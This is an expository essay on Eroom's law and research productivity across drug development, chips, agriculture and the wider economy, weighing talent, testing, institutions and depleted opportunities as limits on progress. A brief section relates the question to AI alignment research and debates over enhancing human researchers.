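# Eroom's law and other fields where growing research talent did not speed progress

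## Talent, testing and institutions as limits on research

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research and development (R&D) halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend is the reverse of Moore's law, the doubling about every two years of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Drug development is the best-documented of the fields where research effort grew for decades while results per unit of effort, which economists call research productivity, fell or stayed flat. Economists disagree about why research productivity falls, and the answer affects what a government or charity should fund to speed up a field.

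The fall is puzzling because the tools of drug research improved greatly over the same years. Jack Scannell, who coined the term "Eroom's law" with colleagues in 2012, listed some of the gains with Jim Bosley in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Determining a protein's three-dimensional structure by x-ray crystallography came to take a thousandth or less of the labour it had taken fifty years earlier. The first human genome sequence took more than ten years and three billion dollars, and by the mid-2010s a laboratory could produce one in a few days for a thousand dollars, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*. Yet the R&D cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, and drug candidates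 now fail in human trials more often than they did in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley see only two possible explanations. Either something cancelled out the gains, or many of the gains did little to help researchers find drugs that work.

### Four explanations

A field may progress slowly because its researchers, however many there are, do not think well enough about its problems to solve them. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) found that a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten programme. This suggests that ability affects who makes the largest advances, but it does not show how much faster mathematics would progress if more such people worked in it.

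Another explanation is that validation, or finding out whether an idea is right by experiment, trial, proof or use, can be slow, expensive or misleading. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that only about one in ten drug candidates that enter human trials wins approval, that development takes ten to fifteen years, and that roughly three-quarters of the cost goes on failures. Tests on animals, for example, can mislead. Researchers have tried more than 1,000 drugs in animals to protect the brain after a stroke, and *Are researchers moving away from animal models*, a review of opinion papers in the field, reports that none benefited patients.

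The stroke case also suggests how a test can mislead even when nobody is careless. In most of the animal studies, researchers block an artery in the brain, reopen it, give the drug and then measure how much tissue has died. A drug passes this test if it limits damage that spreads after the blood returns. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* hypothesizes that damage develops differently in rodents and in people, so that in most patients whose artery doctors have fully reopened, there is little further damage for such a drug to limit. If that is right, making the animal test faster would mostly send more useless drugs into human trials.

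A third explanation is institutional: how funders choose projects, what regulators demand, what incentives firms and universities face, and how much control established scientists have over money, posts and journals. Scannell gives an example from industry in an OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. A firm that pays for a better laboratory model of a disease has trouble keeping the reward, because competitors can pursue the mechanism it revealed without paying for the model, once early human trials have publicly confirmed that mechanism. Some institutional limits slow research for a good reason, which is to protect patients. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s used many patients as experimental material, a practice that may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today.

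Research may also get harder over time because researchers take the easier results first. The usual example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another version of this explanation is that the remaining results are no harder in themselves but require more learning to reach. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who showed that inventors have become older when they obtain their first patent and that research teams have grown. Jones interprets this as a sign that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything.

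A lack of good opportunities, poor testing, institutions and limited talent can all slow the same field, and in drug development some of these causes lead to others. Chemists discovered nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970. Once the patents expired, these drugs became cheap but remained as effective as before, so any new antibiotic has to compete with them. Firms therefore moved towards diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where, as Scannell points out, laboratory models poorly predict what will help patients. Using up good opportunities thus led to a testing problem. Institutions helped to prolong it, since the incentives to build better models are weak, for the reason already given. Talent also matters, at least in principle, because a sufficiently gifted biologist might see how to build a better model.

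Funders need to know which input is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose increase would currently speed the field most. Imagine a field whose researchers propose 100 ideas a year, of which one is right, and whose laboratories can test only ten. If they pick the ten at random, they will find a right idea about once a decade. Twice as many equally able researchers would propose 200 ideas, two of them right, but the laboratories could still test only ten, so the rate of discovery would not change. Ten times the laboratory space, with the original number of researchers, would raise the rate to one a year. Adding laboratories beyond that would not help unless researchers also proposed more ideas.

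The constraint on research sometimes eases in only one part of a field. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the supply of valid screening and disease models may be the major constraint on drug R&D. Around 2010, drug approvals per dollar stopped their long decline and began a modest recovery. Scannell attributes this to modern genetics, which had made it possible to build fairly trustworthy models of some diseases with a simple genetic cause, many of them rare. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases, in which single genes matter less, so valid models of those diseases are still in short supply.

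### Headcount and ability

In the imaginary field above, extra researchers achieved nothing because they were no better than their colleagues at telling good ideas from bad ones. Suppose instead that the number of researchers stayed the same but their ability rose until one idea in twenty was right. The same ten tests a year would then yield a discovery every two years instead of every ten. Headcount and ability (how well each researcher thinks about the field's problems) can therefore have quite different effects even where testing is scarce. Whether ability improves the choice of ideas depends on the field. If the evidence needed to sort good ideas from bad does not yet exist, a more able researcher may still have to wait for the experiment.

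Most long-run data contain little information about researchers' ability. In the 2017 working paper that preceded their article, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing R&D spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives what they call the effective number of researchers. If a field spends $1 billion in a year when such workers earn an average of $100,000, its effective number of researchers is 10,000, whether the money pays for 10,000 people or for 4,000 people and a great deal of equipment. A researcher paid twice that average counts as two. The measure captures ability only as far as pay reflects it, and the total does not show whether the typical researcher was becoming more or less able.

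The typical researcher seems to have become less able. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note that the share of the American labour force employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were mostly in it already, the newcomers must on average have been less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect from earnings, especially those of people who change jobs. Researchers who leave for other kinds of work had been earning less than those who stay, which suggests that people at the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. They estimate that average ability fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. In a later version with data up to 2021, they put the fall at half and conclude that the true decline in research productivity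 is half as large as earlier studies had reported.

Earnings are an indirect measure of how well someone thinks, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how ability is distributed in the population. But other evidence points the same way. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare two generations of young Americans who took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later generation than in the earlier one, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s also received roughly 40 percent fewer patent citations per year than those who started in the 1980s, even after adjustment for general trends over time. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able. They also cite a study of Denmark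 by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which links an expansion of PhD places after a 2002 reform to a substantial drop in the average IQ of those who enrolled.

These figures don't show that research has lost able people. When a profession triples its share of the workforce and its average ability halves, the total ability in it still grows by about half relative to the workforce, and its strongest members may be as strong as ever. The historical record does little to separate the effect of the number of researchers from the effect of their ability. If a field hired ten times as many people and progressed no faster, that is decent evidence that headcount was not its binding constraint. It is much weaker evidence about what the original number of people would have done had they been far more able, because no field has tested this. The record is therefore also weak evidence about proposals for human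 intelligence enhancement, which aim to raise people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means.

### Why the question arose in AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Companies train these systems on large amounts of data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so developers cannot simply inspect a system's goals. The most serious worry is about future systems more capable than the people overseeing them, because people might not notice an alignment error in such a system until it was too late to correct.

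Some people who work on AI alignment think that today's researchers are not able enough to solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not regard alignment as unsolvable, but they think humans are too poor at knowing when they have solved it. An alchemist could feel sure that he could turn lead into gold, and his failure was harmless. An alignment researcher may be just as wrongly confident, and failure would not be harmless. They cite Einstein, who arrived at general relativity from slight evidence, as a sign that people can sometimes find the right answer before experiments confirm it. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might do this reliably,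 and might notice their own rationalisations as they made them.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very uncertain whether human enhancement would work, though they have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising near-term approaches. They also do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against frontier AI development. Their plan needs many such people, years or decades of work, and a halt to that development in the meantime.

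Others deny that ability is what is missing. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to progress on AI alignment and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the view that alignment progress is limited by the capability of whoever or whatever does the research, and so should speed up as AI systems improve and do the research themselves. On that view, some forecasters expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. The paper is about AI labour, so it applies to enhanced human beings only by extension. But it raises the same question as the drug industry's record, which is whether abler researchers would speed up a slow, hard field or run into the same tests and institutions as everyone else.

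### Kinds of evidence

Long-run counts compare research results with the number of researchers or the money spent over several decades. They are good evidence that research productivity fell but poor evidence of why, since all four explanations predict a fall. Formal models help explain the fall by showing how much a better test, an extra researcher or a more able one would contribute under stated assumptions. Their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

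Case histories follow a single field closely enough to show what limited its progress. Fusion energy, where progress has needed large machines, contrasts usefully with protein structure prediction, which an AI system changed abruptly. Natural experiments come closer to isolating a cause, because an event outside researchers' control, such as the death of a leading scientist or the sudden arrival of foreign mathematicians, changes one condition for some people or fields but not for others. The newest evidence comes from AI, which has recently given some fields a lot of research labour in a short time. This evidence includes experiments in which AI agents work on alignment.

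## Eroom's law: drug approvals and research spending since 1950

Scannell, Blanckley, Boldon and colleagues (2012) set out the evidence for Eroom's law in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. For each year, they divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved by the industry's inflation-adjusted R&D spending. A drug counts as new if the FDA has never approved its active ingredient. It may be a new molecular entity, usually a small molecule that chemists can synthesise, or a new biologic, such as an antibody, which living cells produce. New doses and new uses of existing drugs do not count.

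The spending figures came from an annual survey by PhRMA, the trade association of large drug companies in the United States. The survey covered only PhRMA's members, while Scannell and colleagues counted drugs from every company. They estimated that total industry spending since 2004 was 30 to 40 percent higher than the members' total. Unless the survey missed an equally large share of spending in the 1950s, complete figures would show a slightly steeper fall in drugs approved per dollar.

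Halving a number every nine years for sixty years divides it by 2^(60/9), or about 102, so Scannell later described the fall as roughly a hundredfold. The 2012 paper put it at about 80-fold, a figure that reviews such as *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* still repeat. An 80-fold fall is 6.3 halvings, or one every nine and a half years, so both figures reflect the same trend with a little rounding.

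Almost all of the fall in approvals per dollar came from rising spending. According to Scannell, the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year until about 2010, with no decline. If approvals hold steady while approvals per dollar halve every nine years, real spending must double every nine years, or grow by about 8 percent a year.

This steady growth also makes the trend less sensitive to the delay between spending and approval. A drug approved this year results from what companies spent over the previous decade or more, so dividing this year's approvals by this year's spending makes little sense. Scannell and colleagues therefore redrew the series with a five-year delay, and the pattern remained. When spending grows by 8 percent a year, the budget of five years ago is about a third smaller than today's, so using it raises every point on the line by nearly half but doesn't change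 the slope.

Drug research tools also improved outside chemistry and DNA sequencing. The cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold between the mid-1990s and 2012. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that the European Bioinformatics Institute's stock of biological data was doubling about every year. If the number of molecules a company could make and screen had been the limit on drug discovery, finding drugs should have become much cheaper.

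### Four proposed causes

Scannell argues that a good explanation has to account for both the size of the decline and how gradual it was. Approvals per dollar fell at a fairly similar rate in each decade, so no single law, merger wave or failed technology can have caused the whole fall. Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes that could have acted over a long period.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) calls one cause of the decline the "better than the Beatles" problem. New pop songs would be hard to sell if listeners could have every Beatles record for free and never grew bored of them. Drug companies face similar competition from older drugs, in antibiotics and in other areas. Generic versions often settle at around a tenth of the branded price, and since the 1980s health systems have increasingly tried these before paying for anything newer. Generics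 made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 percent today. Nearly all of today's antidepressants were on the market by the early 1990s, so a company with a new one has to persuade doctors and insurers that it beats several cheap drugs that already work.

Showing that a new drug is better than an existing one is expensive because the number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the difference it is meant to detect. If a new antidepressant improves on an old one by half as much as the old one improves on a placebo, a trial comparing the two drugs needs about four times as many patients as the original placebo trial did.

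The Beatles problem differs from the familiar complaint that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell notes that the supply of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite and that plenty of biological mechanisms remain unexploited. New ideas for treating depression or infections may be no harder to find than they were in 1960, but existing drugs have made them less valuable.

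The "cautious regulator" is the tendency of regulators to tighten safety rules and rarely loosen them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later drug scandals led to further requirements, each of which raised the cost of a trial or lowered the odds of approval. Scannell and colleagues also noted that approvals per dollar rose for a few years in the mid-1990s, when the FDA used money from new industry fees to clear a backlog and approved a group of HIV drugs. This is some evidence that the regulator's conduct affects the ratio, though clearing a backlog mostly moves approvals from one year to another.

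In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), Scannell told Lubroth that he still thought the four causes were broadly correct for 1950 to 2010, but that he would now rename the "cautious regulator" problem. The name seems to blame the regulator, who probably reflects what society expects.

"Throw money at it" refers to companies' habit of responding to problems with more staff and bigger budgets. This looked sensible for decades because profits grew fast enough to cover the rising cost of each drug. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending, and its returns stayed well above normal until about 2000. Large budgets also signalled status. Because a few very successful drugs earn a disproportionate share of profits, it is hard for any one company to conclude that it should stop. In a 2020 interview quoted in *Cancer medicines*, Scannell said that while some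 firms are winning, the others can plausibly defend their spending, even though on average they will lose some of it.

In cancer research, for example, about 1,500 compounds were in human trials as of 2018. Companies had advanced them based on laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. Scannell suspects that high American prices for cancer drugs have led companies to develop too many candidates for a limited number of biological targets, but he told Lubroth that no one seems to have analysed this properly.

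The remaining cause is the "basic research–brute force bias", the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds improve the odds that a molecule will be safe and effective in people. Success rates in human trials had not risen in fifty years, despite the new tools.

The history of one kind of drug shows how this could happen. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta-blockers, which treat angina, by testing compounds on beating guinea pig heart tissue. Nobody then knew what the drugs' receptor physically was, but Black's team inferred that it existed from how different tissues responded to different compounds. In the early 1970s Brian Warrington, later a co-author of the 2012 paper, worked with Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls, some of that work used live animals, so a single experiment measured the fall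 in acid, how the body handled the compound and its side effects. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it taught the researchers a great deal.

By the 1990s the usual method was to choose one protein as the target, screen a large library for the molecules that bound to it most strongly, and leave tests in more realistic biological systems until later. This was quicker and easier to scale up. But in the early days, chemists who first optimised a molecule for binding strength often discovered other important flaws when it was too late to fix them. The method also could not have found a drug like metformin, a standard treatment for diabetes, because its effects have not been clearly traced to a single target.

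Overestimating a new tool can explain a decline in research productivity only if companies also gave up better methods. A useless screening machine would by itself reduce approvals per dollar only slightly, because of its price. Scannell argues that companies did give up better methods, including slower experiments of Black's kind and early patient testing that nobody would now permit. In his account, they also lost good animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure, which had little commercial use once the drugs found with them became cheap generics.

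The Beatles problem fits the harder-frontier explanation introduced earlier, though the difficulty is more commercial than scientific. Regulatory caution and the habit of throwing money at problems are institutional causes. The bias towards molecular biology and screening is a testing problem, but it is also partly institutional because the screens needed continued funding.

None of the four is a shortage of able scientists. This does not prove that ability was plentiful, because Scannell and colleagues did not measure it and were explaining a ratio of drugs to dollars. Scannell's later impression, as one consultant, was that industry specialists generally knew far more about disease models than Scannell did, but that their working environment made them, or the people running the company's portfolio, disregard that knowledge. In Scannell's account, specialists asked to judge their own models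 rarely called them bad, because they feared that the company would cut their programmes. If this is typical, companies had much of the ability but did not use it.

### Since 2010

In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell, Baedeker and colleagues reported a modest recovery in approvals per dollar after 2010. They also found that the number of patients eligible for each new drug had fallen, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases.

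More recently, Scannell has been less optimistic, telling Lubroth that approvals per dollar have "bumped around flat" since 2010. That is better than a decline, but it is not a recovery. Annual approvals are so few and erratic that a flat trend is hard to tell from a slow rise. The FDA's drug centre approved 22 new drugs in 2016 and 59 in 2018. A continued decline would be obvious, because at the old rate approvals per dollar would have dropped by more than two-thirds between 2010 and 2025.

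Approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010, so if the ratio of approvals to real spending is flat, spending must have roughly doubled too. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 new drugs for 2025, close to the average of 47 a year over the past decade. Approvals have come faster in 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 by 11 September, and Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, counted 46 by mid-October, half of them with new mechanisms of action. At that pace, 2026 would finish close to the 2018 record.

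These lists show the turn to rare diseases. Half of the 2025 approvals, 23 drugs, had orphan status, which the FDA gives to drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Even if each of the 23 treated a different disease just under that limit, the diseases would affect fewer than 4.6 million Americans in total, while obesity affects about 100 million American adults.

Better genetic models may explain the shift, but so may the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gives companies that develop drugs for rare diseases tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* reports that orphan designations roughly doubled every ten years from the 1980s and nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010. A company can obtain a designation years before approval, so a surge in designations in the 2000s would lead to more approvals in the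 2010s. This fits the timing about as well as the genetic explanation does. The two explanations are hard to separate because a tax credit is worth more to a company that also has a good model of the disease.

Companies have also been testing many more candidates. The data firm Citeline counted 5,995 drugs in development worldwide in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025. The count fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, the first fall since the mid-1990s, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. Part of that drop comes from a change in how Citeline collects its data, which probably inflated the 2025 count. Citeline thinks the total has been fairly flat for a few years. That fits Scannell's remark to Lubroth that the habit of throwing money at problems has probably weakened since returns began to fall.

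Returns on drug research depend on prices and market size as well as on science, and they have moved quite differently from approvals. The consultancy Deloitte estimates the internal rate of return that the largest drug companies can expect on their drugs in late-stage development, which is in effect the interest rate that their R&D money earns.

| Year | Expected return on R&D |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% |
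| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 7.0% |

The jump in 2021 came from COVID-19 products. Returns fell to their low in 2022 when the most valuable of these products won approval and left the late-stage pipeline. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* calls that collapse partly a statistical artefact. The recent recovery depends heavily on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. Without them, the 2025 return would be 2.9 percent instead of 7.0 percent.

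Deloitte also finds that the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, and says that inflation is not the main reason. It attributes the rise to complicated trials, rare diseases whose patients are hard to recruit, and competition for the same patients, above all in cancer. The increase may not reflect the whole industry, because Deloitte follows only large companies, and Scannell warns that such samples are prone to show a decline even when the industry has none. Luck plays a large part in drug research, and companies attract attention after they succeed, so their later results tend to fall back towards the average.

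### What the ratio leaves out

A count of approvals gives every drug the same weight. One of the 2026 approvals is daraxonrasib, which Hume reports doubled median survival in patients whose pancreatic cancer had already been treated once. Another is an imaging agent that helps doctors tell whether a brain tumour has returned or the scan shows the effects of treatment. Each adds one to the total, as did a 2025 product that combines pembrolizumab, a cancer antibody already sold for a decade, with an enzyme that allows doctors to inject it under the skin.

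Some important advances do not add to the count of new drugs. The FDA first approved semaglutide, the best-known GLP-1 drug, for diabetes in 2017. Its approval of the same ingredient for obesity in 2021 did not raise the count, although the new use helped to transform the industry's finances.

A measure of health gained would be better in principle. Scannell doubts that anyone can calculate it precisely for individual drugs, because doctors may take decades to learn how best to use a drug, and surgery and diagnosis change in the meantime. Averages can also mislead because drugs differ so much in value. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 allowed billions of people to return to normal life, while most new drugs offer marginal gains. Economists have tried to estimate the life-years saved per unit of research, but for whole diseases rather than individual drugs.

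Estimates of the cost of developing a drug are also uncertain. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known ones. Wouters and colleagues used public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and estimated a median of $985 million per new drug and a mean of about $1.3 billion. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and estimated about $2.8 billion. These figures include the cost of failures and of tying up capital for years, and they depend on assumptions about both. Still, a two- or threefold disagreement about the current cost is small compared with a hundredfold change since 1950.

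The objection about safety is more fundamental. A drug approved in 1955 came with much less evidence than one approved today, so companies may now be getting a better product for their money. Before 1962, American law did not require them to prove that a drug worked, and the FDA later judged many older drugs ineffective. Some of the apparent productivity of the 1950s therefore came from medicines that did not help patients. Each refusal also lowers that year's approvals per dollar, even if it spares patients a harmful or useless treatment. In 2025, the FDA sent 19 letters declining to approve 18 new drugs as submitted.

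The objection is valid, but nobody has put a convincing value on the extra safety, so it is unclear how much of the fall it offsets. It is unlikely to offset all of it. Many candidates fail in human trials because they do not work, and a more relaxed regulator could approve them without making them useful medicines. Safety also does not require all of the delay. During the pandemic, flexible regulators, trial protocols agreed in advance and coordinated investment shortened development times, and Deloitte complains that companies and regulators lost the urgency to work this way once the emergency receded.

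The ratio's most important limitation as a guide to talent is that it measures effort in dollars. R&D budgets pay for hospitals, trial patients and manufacturing as well as scientists, and scientists' pay has risen. Suppose, for illustration, that the real cost of employing a scientist doubled between 1950 and 2010, and that the share of the budget spent on scientists fell from three-quarters to a half. A hundredfold rise in real spending would then have paid for only about 33 times as many scientists. If they were producing about as many new drugs a year as before, the fall in output per scientist would still be very large.

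## Research effort and results across the economy

Drug development might be a special case, since few other industries need a regulator's permission for each product or compete with their own cheap products from decades ago. Bloom and colleagues looked for the same pattern in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. They began with an equation that many theories of economic growth share:

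growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Nobody can observe research productivity directly, so Bloom and colleagues calculated it by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in a measure such as the number of transistors on a chip or the harvest from an acre. Many theories assume that research productivity is constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at the same percentage forever.

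Computer chips are the clearest test. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, amounts to a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing the R&D spending of several dozen chip firms and equipment makers by the pay of highly educated workers. This effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. With constant research productivity, the growth rate would also have risen by a factor of 18, to more than 600 percent a year. It stayed at about 35 percent, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year.

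The estimated fall in research productivity for chips depends on whose spending counts. A narrow definition of chip research gives an 8-fold fall and a broad one gives a 26-fold fall. Intel's figures alone would give a 347-fold fall, but only because Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, although some of them will duplicate each other's work. When Bloom and colleagues instead assumed that doubling the effort yields about 68 percent more ideas, the estimated fall was about 9-fold rather than 18-fold.

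### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Research productivity also fell in nearly every other case. The table gives figures from the 2017 working paper, which differ slightly from those published in 2020. Effort is the effective number of researchers, except in medicine, where it is the number of published papers on clinical trials.

| Measure of results | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
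|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Growth in corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Growth in wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Sales growth of 469 listed US firms | three decades from 1980 | 4-fold | 9-fold |
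| US productivity growth | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by around 1.5 percent a year from 1960, with no sign of speeding up as research expanded. Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold if only research on better seeds is counted, but 12-fold if research on pests and weeds is included. On the broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

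In medicine, Bloom and colleagues could not get research spending for each disease, so they counted publications. In the mid-1980s, the ratio for cancer was more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial. By 2006 it was just over one. A count of trials ignores their size, so some of this fall may come from doctors publishing more small trials. The ratio rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in some fields become easier to find before they become harder.

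Among firms, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year, averaged across several measures. At that rate, a firm needs 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier to achieve the same growth. For the whole economy, the measure of results is growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. This growth slowed by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, so most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. Effort here includes spending on software, books, music and films. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

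Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chip density doubled more than twenty times. Each doubling lowered research productivity by only about 13 percent, so chip designers were not running out of ideas unusually fast. In the economy as a whole, where productivity grows slowly, the same calculation implies that one doubling of total factor productivity makes further growth about ten times harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because demand for better chips was growing fast enough to justify the rising cost.

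### Is constant percentage growth the right standard?

These findings depend on expecting a fixed number of researchers to produce a fixed percentage improvement. Clancy, of the Institute for Progress, illustrates the problem with corn in an OECD essay, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*. American yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while total agricultural research stayed roughly constant. A gain of 1.5 bushels is 1.5 percent of a yield of 100 bushels but only 1 percent of a yield of 150. By the standard of Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell by a third, even though the same research effort added about as many bushels each year as before.

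Whether research productivity in chips rose or fell depends on how it is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* says chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density takes more people than it did at the start. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if measured by the growth rate of chip density, but rose more than 160,000-fold if measured by transistors added to a chip per effective researcher.

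Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose the percentage standard because living standards have grown by a fairly steady percentage for more than a century, and growth theory tries to explain that pattern. They used other measures for medicine and drugs. Life expectancy rises by a fairly constant number of years per decade, so in medicine they counted years of life saved, and for drugs they counted approvals. Research productivity fell in both cases. The objection may not hold for corn either. They estimate that corn research rose at least fivefold, so if the yearly gain in bushels stayed constant, the number of bushels gained per unit of research fell by the same factor.

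Another difficulty is that some farming research only prevents losses. As pests evolve, resistant wheat varieties lose their resistance. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues treat every idea as fully effective as soon as the research is funded and useful forever. In agriculture, research can take decades to have its greatest effect, and the effect eventually wears off.

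Suppose that 15 percent of useful knowledge becomes obsolete each year and that researchers add 15 units a year. The stock of knowledge will settle at 100 units, where 15 new units replace the 15 lost. Growth is then zero, and so is research productivity as Bloom and colleagues calculate it, although researchers are finding ideas as fast as ever. Alston and Pardey found the same basic trend in their own data, a 38-fold fall in US productivity growth per unit of research between 1935 and 2005, close to the published estimate of Bloom and colleagues. But they dispute that it shows researchers becoming less productive. The distinction is of limited use to funders, because research that only replaces obsolete knowledge still has to be paid for.

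### New kinds of technology

In a 2021 essay cited by Clancy, Guzey and Rischel argue against Bloom and colleagues that progress may come mainly from inventing new things rather than improving old ones. For example, people got faster transport by replacing horses with cars, not by breeding faster horses. Research productivity could fall within every technology without falling overall, as long as researchers keep moving to new ones.

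Some of the measures already allow for this. Years of life saved include the effects of antibiotics, chemotherapy and later treatments. A firm's sales can grow because it has invented a new product. Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, and the fall by that measure was among the largest. But broader measures also reflect more influences besides research, such as a firm selling more because it has entered a bigger market. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes much of the American slowdown since 2000 to changes such as people spending more on services and moving house less often.

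In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) used a text-analysis program to sort more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic grew, peaked and then lost ground to newer ones, while the total number of articles kept rising. Economists may well exhaust the easy questions within a topic without the whole field slowing down. But the number of authors grew by 4.7 percent a year and the number of articles by only 3.2 percent, a gap that would reduce articles per author by almost two-thirds over seventy years. Aghion and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to economists publishing in a wider range of journals than their sample covers. Article counts are also a weak measure of ideas, because journals can always print more articles.

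### Ideas that never reach the market

An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* argues that Bloom and colleagues measured how well researchers find ideas together with how well the economy uses them. It gives the example of plant breeders who produce better seeds every year, but whose seeds farmers think are too risky to buy. Yields would stagnate, and research productivity would appear to fall.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 and compared the patents with firms' R&D spending. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose by about half. To check that firms were not just patenting trivial things, the researchers also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs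 per R&D dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell back, but ended above their initial level.

Fort and colleagues also examined how a firm's patenting changed when it spent more on R&D. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a firm's R&D spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase was associated with nearly 5 percent more. This is hard to reconcile with a steep fall in research productivity, though it does not prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents. The inflation adjustment does not explain why these results differ from those of Bloom and colleagues. Fort and colleagues used consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than skilled workers' pay, so adjusting by pay would have made the rise in patents per unit of effort even larger.

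The results differ partly because the studies cover different firms. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded companies, and in that group Fort and colleagues also found fewer patents per R&D dollar by the end of the period, though more breakthroughs. These companies account for a shrinking share of American patents. Many older studies relied on manufacturers, whose share of breakthroughs fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s.

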